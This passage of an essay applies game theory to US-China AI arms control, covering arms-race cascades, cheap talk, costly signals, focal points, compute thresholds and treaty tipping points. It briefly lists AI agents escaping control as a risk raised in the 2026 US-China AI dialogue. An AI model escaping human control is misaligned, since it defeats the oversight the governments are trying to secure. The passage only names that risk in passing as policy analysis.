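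When players have slightly different private estimates, peace between equals survives only if C − T exceeds P − S, which is the condition for risk dominance. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful rival the predatory motive for war, and the gain from not being caught unprepared the preemptive motive. Peace can still collapse when neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, because each fears being caught unprepared.

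Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons deter attack, while intermediate ones can destabilize peace. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two groups gets 10 from peace, 8 from attacking a peaceful rival, 5 if both attack, and 4 if it is attacked while peaceful. Peace holds because a group loses more by attacking a peaceful rival (10 − 8 = 2) than by staying peaceful when the rival attacks (5 − 4 = 1). Now both groups acquire weapons that mostly hurt whoever is hit first, and the last three payoffs fall to 7, 4 and 0. Attacking has become less attractive, but peace collapses because 10 − 7 is less than 4 − 0. If the weapons become so destructive that those payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 0, peace is safe again. An AI system that could cripple an unprepared rival but not one already on alert would be a worrying intermediate case.

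Unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little from striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is less optimistic about inequality. Which model fits depends on whether the side that is behind could catch up with a burst of effort.

The study also supports protecting the victim by promising that outsiders will eventually stop a war. When each group has only a private estimate of the payoffs, this promise can make peace more secure by limiting what a victim loses. It works best when a victim would otherwise keep falling further behind, which is what many people expect to happen to the loser of an AI race. If both groups know the payoffs exactly, however, the promise makes war more likely, because it shortens the conflict that would have punished the attacker.

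### How a few aggressive governments can start an arms race

In the global game, both governments estimate the same thing. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, instead consider two governments that are unsure about each other's motives and must each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, the other loses d. Each government that builds bears a cost c, which includes political and moral costs and which only that government knows. A government that builds alone also gains a small advantage µ. So C is 0, S is −d, P is −c and T is µ − c.

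A government whose cost is below µ always builds. Every other government would prefer that nobody build, but would build if it were sure that its rival would.

Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of possible governments always build. For a government with a cost of 0.8, avoiding the 5% risk of losing 10 is worth 0.5, and the 95% chance of gaining an advantage is worth 0.38. The total is 0.88, which exceeds its cost, so it builds. Every other government with a cost below 0.88 does the same, which brings the share that builds to 11%. At an 11% risk, governments with costs up to about 1.46 build, and the share rises to 18%. It then climbs to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and in the next step every government builds.

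An arms race is now the only equilibrium, even though there is a 90% chance that neither government is among the 5%. The general condition for this result is F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less.

The chain breaks if too few governments are only slightly more reluctant to build than the one before. If 5% always build and the rest have costs between 5 and 8, a 5% risk doesn't persuade any of the rest to build, and restraint can survive. It can also survive when both sides know one government's preferences, provided that government is sufficiently reluctant to build. Openness by one side could therefore help both hold back, which is encouraging if the United States and China are unlikely to become equally transparent.

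Baliga and Sjöström find that talking can also help governments reach restraint. Before deciding whether to build weapons, each government sends a dovish or a hawkish message. Very aggressive governments pretend to be doves, hoping to arm against an unarmed rival. Ordinary governments honestly say they are doves. Governments in between say they are hawks, because they care most about matching their rival and a hawkish message removes any doubt about what will follow. If both messages are hawkish, neither government builds. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both build. If both are dovish, only very aggressive governments build.

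Moderately aggressive governments send hawkish messages, which separates them from the governments claiming to be doves. An ordinary government then has to fear only the few very aggressive ones in that group, so fear no longer spreads. If very aggressive governments are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. The model shows that talk can convey information even without a penalty for lying, though it is hard to imagine two governments threatening each other and both concluding that they are safe.

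The historical cases are less clear-cut. In 1912 Britain tried to stop a battleship race through friendly negotiation, but Germany took a hawkish line. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. The 1963 test ban between the United States and the Soviet Union may have involved sincere doves on both sides.

Talk can't solve a problem that Thomas Schelling described in 1960, in which each side fears that a false alarm will make the other attack. The remedy is a better warning system. In some conflicts, fear instead makes players less aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression discourages the other's, as in the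 game of chicken.

### Is a promise worth anything?

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that even a promise to play the better equilibrium may give the listener no information. In his example, T, C, P and S are 8, 9, 7 and 0. A player wants its partner to restrain whatever it plans to do itself, because the partner's restraint raises its payoff from 0 to 9 if it restrains and from 7 to 8 if it races. It will therefore promise restraint in either case, and its partner can't learn from the promise what it plans to do. A player gains nothing by breaking a promise its partner believed, but the partner needs to be seven-eighths sure that the player will restrain before restraint is worth the risk.

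Aumann's argument applies whenever T exceeds P. AI almost certainly meets this condition, because any government planning to race would prefer that its rival not race.

One answer is that a government may make its promise before it has decided what to do. If it expects its rival to believe the promise, its own best choice is to show restraint as promised. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic in 1996 but suspected that talk would work anyway. Baliga and Sjöström give a more formal reply. In their equilibrium, governments send different messages when some care more than others about avoiding a mismatch, even though all of them want their rivals to disarm.

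Experiments partly support both sides. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues used a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player planning to choose it had nothing to gain by lying. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could send a message and about nine times in ten when both could.

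Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, then compared this with games of Aumann's type, in which players want their partners to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. Talk still moved players toward the better equilibrium in these games, but less effectively.

*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's game with written messages from one player to the other. When the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, the receiver took the risky cooperative option after 94% of messages promising cooperation (297 of 315). Without messages, players chose that option about 35% of the time. But when receivers knew the sender had already chosen an action, messages made no statistically detectable difference.

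For governments too, it matters whether the promise comes before the decision. A leader who promises to slow down before deciding whether to start a crash program is in the situation where promises worked. But if the leader may already have started one in secret, the situation is closer to Aumann's case, and a rival has little reason to believe the promise.

### Reassurance that costs something

When others doubt its promises, a government can try to prove its intentions through its actions. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a trustworthy state can reassure a rival with a gesture that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make. He uses this idea to explain the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions, including large cuts to Soviet forces, that were hard to reconcile with a plan for expansion.

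High cost alone doesn't make a gesture informative. Suppose a trustworthy government has the stag hunt payoffs of 3, 4, 2 and 0 for T, C, P and S, while an exploiter has the same payoffs except that its T is 5. If the rival will restrain when reassured and race otherwise, winning its trust raises the trustworthy government's payoff from 2 to 4 and the exploiter's from 2 to 5. Because the exploiter gains more from being trusted, it would burn any sum of money that the trustworthy government would be willing to burn.

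An exploiter has to lose more from the gesture than a trustworthy government does. Suppose a government dismantles a data center it would need for a crash program. A government that intends to hold back loses 1, since it wouldn't have used the center much, and ends up with 3, compared with 2 if it makes no gesture. An exploiter loses 4, because it can no longer exploit its rival effectively, and ends up with 1 instead of 2. Only the trustworthy government makes the gesture, so the rival can believe it.

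A government can safely give up only so much, because if its rival turns out to be the exploiter, dismantling its data center will have left it worse off. A very small concession convinces nobody, because an exploiter can copy it, and a very large one may be too frightening to make. The rival must also be able to tell how much the government gave up. Closing an obsolete facility looks much like closing a useful one, and spending on AI safety may be a poor signal, because a government that wants to race also wants systems it can control.

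As Baliga and Sjöström explain, Kydd's 1997 model of distrust between states has only two types of state, greedy ones and security seekers, so fear can't spread from one type to the next. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. When governments can be nervous to different degrees, reassurance must also persuade slightly nervous governments that moderately nervous ones won't arm.

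### How many players?

The best-known evidence on coordination comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. They put people in groups of 14 to 16 and had each person choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

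Any number from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and everyone does best when all choose 7. In the first round, only 2 of the 107 players chose 1. By the tenth, 77 did, and the lowest choice in each of the seven groups had fallen to 1. When people played in fixed pairs instead, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

Arithmetic makes the difference less surprising. Suppose everyone will choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will too. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7. With 14 others choosing independently, each must be at least 95% likely to, so the group can fail even if nearly everyone in it is trustworthy.

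Talking can also help larger groups coordinate. In experiments published in 2007, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found that groups of nine coordinated much better when they could exchange messages at no cost before playing games of this kind.

If the United States and China remain the only governments that matter at the frontier, they resemble the successful pairs more than the failing groups. Adding a third or fourth power would make restraint harder to reach, especially if any one of them could ruin the benefits by racing. A single player choosing 1 did this in the experiment, but one small country racing with little computing power probably wouldn't take away all the benefits of American and Chinese restraint.

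The laboratory also removes many of the reasons for distrust. The players knew the payoffs exactly and each decided alone, while a government's policy can change after an election or a dispute between ministries. But governments have months to talk and far more ways to check what they hear, so in that respect they may be better placed to trust each other than students exchanging notes.

The pairs also had little to lose from a mistake. A player who chose 7 against a partner's 1 earned 60 cents less than by playing safe, and could try again a minute later. A government that holds back while its rival builds a decisive lead may have no second chance. Governments could get closer to the experiment's conditions by slowing down in steps small enough that either side could survive being cheated on any one of them.

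## Why do negotiators settle on some commitments rather than others?

Two governments that are both willing to limit AI development still have to agree on a limit. They could cap training runs at almost any size, forbid certain capabilities, or stop development altogether. Several of these limits could each be an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the governments reach.

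In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed that negotiators settle on focal points, options that people converge on because each expects the others to find them obvious. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Any place and hour would do if both chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station was a focal point even though it was no better for meeting than a library or a bar.

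A focal point has to be both prominent and unique. In one experiment, Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to pick a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

### When each side prefers different terms

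Focal points can also work when the players disagree about which outcome is best. In another of Schelling's games, three players called A, B and C each wrote down the three letters in any order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. C would win only $1 if everyone wrote ABC, but 14 of 16 C's wrote it, along with 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, a randomly chosen A, B and C would all write ABC about 55% of the time. If everyone ordered the letters at random, their lists would match less than 3% of the time.

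In a military version, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a battle, and each had to draw a boundary on the same map without consulting the other. On each side, 14 people drew it along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. A road might have worked as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

Extra information can weaken a focal point. Schelling asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally. Adding more measures of AI capability to a treaty might likewise make a simple rule less obvious to negotiators.

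Schelling's samples were small and informal. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) reported a later experiment in which prominent labels helped people coordinate when both players were paid equally, but lost much of their effect when each option paid one player even slightly more than the other. Governments negotiating over AI have far more at stake in the terms, so prominence alone probably won't settle a serious conflict between them.

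Schelling thought that focal points still matter when the parties can talk, as governments can, because each side would prefer many possible deals to no deal and so has to guess how far the other will give way. In a passage quoted in *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, he wrote that the outcome must be "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". A third party can suggest that point. In one of Schelling's games, the loser and the finder of $16 had to write down compatible claims or lose the money, and a mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. All 15 players followed the suggestion, though it was not binding. A scientific panel or a published draft treaty could influence AI negotiations in a similar way.

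### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

European armies had poison gas during the Second World War but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. Schelling observed that each side could recognize "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances. The European powers had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons, but according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the treaty itself doesn't explain their restraint. It gave them a rule they could keep if they wanted to, and they had a reason to keep it because breaking it risked retaliation in kind.

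A limit on kind rather than amount is also easier to defend after a small violation. A single gas shell breaks a ban on gas, but under a limit of 100 shells a month, the 110th could be a miscount, and 110 is no more natural a place to stop than 120. Schelling made a similar point about retreating armies. Both sides can expect an army to make a stand at a river, but once it retreats further, neither knows where it will stop.

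Governments sometimes agree on matters of degree, such as how many weapons each side may have. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two governments had held formal talks, exchanged data and inspected each other's bases, which wartime enemies can do little of. A numerical limit on AI would probably need similar talks, data exchanges and inspections.

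### Power and patience

Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that power determines which of several possible agreements states adopt. He doubted that the main obstacle to international cooperation is finding a deal that benefits everyone. In areas such as radio frequencies and telecommunications, states could choose among several efficient agreements (ones where no change could help one side without hurting another), but they disagreed about which to choose. As power shifted between states, so did the rules in these two areas. In satellite imaging and cross-border broadcasting, strong states could act without anyone's consent, and they did so without agreeing on common rules.

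A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, threaten to make disagreement worse for the others, or act first. Suppose, as before, that two governments, A and B, each get 4 from agreement on their own preferred terms, 3 from agreement on the other's, and 2 from no agreement. If A can irrevocably commit to its own terms first, B does best to accept them, because it then gets 3 instead of 2.

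At the Washington naval talks of 1921 and 1922, the United States proposed limiting American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 10:10:6, close to existing strengths. Japan wanted 7 instead of 6. American codebreakers read messages showing that Tokyo would accept 6, so the American negotiators held firm and got 6. A round ratio based on existing fleets was an obvious kind of agreement, but 7 was as round a number as 6, so the choice between them came down to a contest of power.

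An equal ceiling on AI training runs would require the United States to give up more than China if American companies have more computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in developing its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its proposed halt would give up the American technological lead. If Krasner is right, American negotiators will press for terms that preserve at least part of this lead, and they will be less likely to get them as China catches up.

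James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains why caring about the future can make agreement harder to reach. Governments that care about future benefits have more reason to keep an agreement once they have it, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time.

If the same payoffs recur every year, a government that refuses its rival's terms for a year gives up 1 that year but gains 1 in every later year if the rival then gives in. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is the weight the government gives next year relative to this year. If the discount factor is 0.9, all later years together are worth nine times as much as this one, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival is more than 11% likely to give in. If it is 0.5, all later years together are worth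 only as much as this year, so waiting is never worthwhile.

The danger of an AI race makes delay more harmful. If a year of racing harms each government by 2 units instead of 1, waiting is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 22% likely to give in. But a government that expects to pull ahead may also wait because it hopes to have a stronger bargaining position next year.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

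Several laws and proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which AI systems need special treatment.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | Developers report to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings duties on testing, security and incident reporting |
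| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers have safety and transparency duties |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | 10^24 | Training is illegal |

Suppose an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A thousand of these chips would perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and 100,000 would perform 10^26 in the same time.

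The American threshold seems to have been chosen mostly for convenience. President Biden's executive order set it at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, and offered no calculation linking that number to a level of danger. No publicly known model had used that much computation when he signed the order, so the threshold covered future systems without burdening existing ones.

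European negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, less than two months later. Copying the American number would have excluded every publicly known model. The European Commission explained that 10^25 covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators therefore chose a number in this range because of the models it would cover, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25.

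The states are the clearest case of copying. California's law repeats both the federal executive order's figure of 10^26 and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", even though President Trump had revoked the order eight months before the governor signed the law. A state that chose 7 × 10^25 would have had to explain why, and companies would have had another number to track. California also limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

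Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies the dangers of superintelligence, give the fullest reasoning in their draft agreement. They say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and that setting the threshold too high could be disastrous, so they suggest a low one. They also note that some models near the frontier are only slightly above their ceiling of 10^24 operations, with estimates of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

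This reasoning supports a low number but not exactly 10^24, since a threshold three times as high would fit the argument almost as well. The main thresholds are all powers of ten, which suggests that people use reasons to find roughly the right size and then choose the nearest round number. One exception is a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which used 3 × 10^25 operations for models that a developer had adapted from existing ones.

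The draft agreement also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. The cap therefore makes it impractical to secretly train a model above the strict ceiling on one small cluster, but a developer could still use one to train a model that requires approval without seeking it.

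The main objection to all these numbers is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). At that rate, developers could match the performance of a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about 27 months, and with 10^24 after about four and a half years. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when people use it, which doesn't count toward training compute.

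Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed compute thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination. Some mistakes in a filter are tolerable if regulators test the models it selects and can add others. Mistakes are a much bigger problem for a treaty that bans only large training runs, which is why the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers also restricts research that would improve AI capabilities.

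Lawmakers can allow a numerical threshold to be updated. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, and California requires a state agency to review its definitions each year. But each revision of an international limit would reopen the argument over terms, and a number that changes often is less useful as a focal point. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance to a simple schedule, such as lowering the ceiling tenfold every two years, though technical progress might not match that schedule.

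### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The closest thing to a "no gas" rule for AI is the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Peru in November 2024. Both governments affirmed in their summaries of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine either makes that decision or it doesn't, but the understanding is less clear about a machine that prepares a recommendation for a president with ten minutes to decide.

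The United States now describes a broader version. After Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The word "major" again raises questions of degree. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as a whole.

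According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this broader agreement. In the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account mentions no military limit; only the American account includes that specific commitment.

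The September 2026 agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel is better documented. China and the United States had just held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

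The governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, uses the Chinese name, which means "China–US artificial intelligence dialogue". The two sides' descriptions otherwise match in substance, and both include talks about risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another meeting by November.

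In Schelling's coordination games, players won only if they all made the same choice. Diplomats, by contrast, can agree on a meeting even if each government calls it whatever suits its audience at home. Differences in naming matter more for a rule, because a rule on "superintelligence" could cover very different systems from a rule on "AI".

Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the next talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, apparently of November. It remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or produced any result. Ten days before that date, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert,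 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### A halt or a speed limit?

A complete halt seems a more natural focal point for an agreement on AI development than a slowdown. VOA quotes US Representative Yassamin Ansari calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. People can understand this demand immediately, while a demand to slow down leaves open by how much. Governments could limit the yearly growth in training compute to 50%, 100% or 200%, and each government would have reasons to prefer one figure over another.

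Governments and companies would give up less under a speed limit than under a halt, because they could keep developing AI. They would also have more time to learn whether the danger is as serious as supporters of a halt believe. Suppose each government values racing at 2, a halt at 3 and a speed limit at 4. If failed negotiations would leave them racing, proposing a halt has the higher expected value only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as proposing a speed limit. A government that considers continued development extremely dangerous would value a halt at 4 and a speed limit at 3, so it would have little reason to propose a speed limit unless a halt seemed unattainable.

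A halt also becomes more complicated when it is written as an agreement. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, so it has to distinguish using a model from training one. It would also allow small training runs, so it needs two compute thresholds, a cap on unmonitored chips and a definition of forbidden research. Although the draft would ban superintelligence outright, most of the rules enforcing that ban would set quantitative limits. Still, a large new training run would violate a halt more obviously than it would violate a limit on the speed of AI development, where inspectors might have to decide whether a run was 10% too big.

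Governments could also forbid training runs larger than any they have already completed. They could then keep developing AI at the present scale, and the largest completed run would set the limit. Schelling found that people tend to coordinate on the status quo. In one game, one player had a sheet marked with an X and the other had a blank sheet. If exactly one sheet ended up with an X, the player holding it would win $3 and the other $2. Otherwise, neither would win anything. Of the players who started with the X, 18 of 22 kept it, and 14 of 19 players with blank sheets left them blank, even though this gave them the smaller prize.

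Countries would still conflict over the terms of a freeze. If each country could match only its own largest training run so far, the country with the larger one would keep its advantage. If both could match the largest run anywhere, the other country could catch up. The United States and China would probably disagree about which of these rules "freeze" naturally means.

### How to tell whether a focal point mattered

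Focal points are easy to identify after an agreement. If American officials had chosen 10^27 operations, somebody could have called that number focal too. To test the explanation, researchers would have to list the possible terms beforehand and ask people to predict which ones negotiators would choose. It would count against the explanation if negotiators repeatedly chose terms that almost nobody had predicted.

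Another test of whether an option is a focal point is whether people choose it more often when they need to match someone else. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran this test in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). People asked to write down any positive number most often chose 7, but those who had to match a partner most often chose 1. A popular choice is therefore not necessarily a focal point. California's use of the 10^26 threshold may reflect a need to match other rules, or only the convenience of borrowing a definition. Borrowing would be the better explanation if the states later changed their thresholds separately, with little concern for matching each other.

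One simpler explanation for the American and Chinese commitments on AI is that neither government had to give up much to make them. Neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so promising not to do so required no visible change. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the broader military understanding. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

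Vagueness also makes agreement easier. Two governments can endorse human control without defining it, and they can promise to report serious incidents without saying which incidents are serious. Focal points explain why people agree on something specific, so they explain little when the parties leave the specifics open.

Leaders may also want an agreement to show voters. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, and that a farm deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Chen considered AI harder than farm trade, but the same incentives would favor the least demanding promises about AI.

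Most of what the two governments have agreed so far can be explained by its being vague and easy to keep. The promise about nuclear weapons fits the focal-point explanation well, but it was also easy to keep, so it can't show which explanation is right. A clear limit that both governments observed even after it became hard to keep would be stronger evidence. A threshold for reporting AI incidents could provide such evidence, because the country with more advanced systems would probably have more embarrassing incidents to report.

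## Can a few early adopters tip the rest into an agreement?

A few governments could start an agreement on AI and hope that others join. Their decision depends partly on how each new member changes the incentives of the states still outside. If joining becomes more advantageous as membership grows, the agreement may have a tipping point, a number of members beyond which each remaining state gains by joining. Schelling explored such processes in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), and the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a related model the same year.

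In a simple example, ten states are considering a common standard for testing AI models. A state that adopts it loses 4 points from the burden of complying and gains 1 point for each other adopter, because adopters accept the same test results. A state that doesn't adopt gets 0. It is stable for no state to adopt, because a lone adopter would get −4. It is also stable for all ten to adopt, because each gets 5 and would get 0 by leaving.

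Now suppose five states commit to adopting regardless of what the others do. The sixth state would have five fellow adopters and gain 1, so it joins. The seventh gains 2, and once the tenth joins, every member gets 5. The first five only break even until the sixth joins, but a state that adopted alone would lose 4. If only four states are committed, the fifth is indifferent and the process may never start.

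The cascade can also run backwards. A state that leaves the full agreement alone gives up 5 and would soon want to return. But if six leave at once, each of the remaining four has only three partners and loses 1, so they leave too. A higher cost makes the agreement more fragile. If adopting costs 8 instead of 4, full membership still pays each state 1, but after two departures the other eight each lose 1 and the agreement collapses. Returning the cost to 4 wouldn't restore it, since the first state to rejoin would still lose 4.

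In Granovetter's model, people have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before they will. If the ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first adopts alone, the second follows, and eventually all ten adopt. If the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody follows the first, even though the average willingness to adopt has hardly changed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) credits Granovetter with explaining how such small disturbances can trigger large cascades. Diplomats could therefore know roughly how most governments feel about an AI agreement and still be badly wrong about how many will join.

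### Why public goods don't tip

If a few governments make their AI safer, everyone faces less danger, so much of the benefit of restraint goes to states that didn't exercise any. Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be excluded from it.

Suppose each of ten states chooses whether to contribute to safety. A contributor spends 5, and each contribution gives every state 2, including the contributor. A state therefore always does 3 better by staying out. Each additional contributor also raises an outsider's payoff, which is 6 when three states contribute and 18 when nine do.

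An agreement can still hold if it is small. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that, with these payoffs, a self-enforcing agreement has three members, however many countries there are. Each of the three gets 6 from their combined contributions and gives up 5, for a gain of 1. If one left, the other two would each get only 4 for the 5 they gave up, so they would stop contributing and the state that left would lose its gain. A fourth member would do better to leave, because the other three would still contribute and it would get 6 for nothing instead of a net 3.

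With ten states, this agreement produces a total gain of 45 (3 for the members together and 42 for the outsiders), compared with 150 if everyone contributed. With a hundred states, it produces 585 out of a possible 19,500. This pattern underlies Barrett's finding that treaties do little when many countries share a resource, which he developed in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Barrett and Dannenberg also cite the book for the point that states find it harder to get others to participate in a treaty than to get the participants to comply.

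### Treaties designed to tip

Governments can sometimes turn a public good into a tipping game by changing what a treaty regulates. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, give the example of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. Most oil pollution at sea used to come from tankers flushing out ballast water mixed with oil. For more than fifty years governments tried to limit these discharges directly, which was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. The new tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, but officials could easily check whether a ship had them.

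The equipment rule also gave the treaty a tipping point. A coastal state could protect itself by turning away tankers without separate tanks, and a tanker that can't enter many ports is worth little to its owner. Once enough ports had adopted the rule, owners wanted to install the tanks, and other states gave up little by adopting it too. Nearly all oil tankers now comply.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and bans trade in them between members and nonmembers. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell CFCs and more reason to switch to substitutes. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the economist Ulrich Wagner's finding that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade ban. Members could meet their targets with any substitute, so early members drew others into this treaty without forcing an expensive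 technology on anyone.

Joining early can still be risky. In the testing standard example, three states that adopt before anyone else lose 2 each. A clause that brings the agreement into force only after six states have ratified it removes this risk, so a country "can't lose by signing", as Barrett and Dannenberg put it. States that ratify don't have to do anything until the sixth has ratified. Each of the six then gains 1, and the other four have reason to join.

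An agreement that took effect with only three members would leave them with losses, while one that required all ten states to join would let any one of them block the other nine. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. Negotiators can also set a threshold based on members' share of the regulated activity. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricts.

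An entry-into-force clause doesn't create a tipping point by itself. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 ratifications, including countries responsible for 55% of the industrialized world's carbon dioxide emissions, and it took effect in 2005. But it didn't disadvantage countries that stayed out, and reaching the threshold didn't lead them to join. The United States never ratified, Canada withdrew, and Japan declined to take part in the second phase.

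### "We will if they will"

Governments can get the same protection without a treaty by making conditional pledges. In the testing example, six governments could each pledge to adopt the standard once five others have made the same pledge. All six pledges would take effect when the sixth government made its own. The compact among American states on presidential electors works this way.

A government's conditional pledge has to depend on what the others have pledged, not on what they have done. If each government promises to act only after the others have acted, all of them can keep their promises forever while nothing happens. Governments also do better to require no more partners than they need. If ten governments each required nine partners, one refusal would stop everyone, but if six of them required only five, those six would go ahead even if the other four refused.

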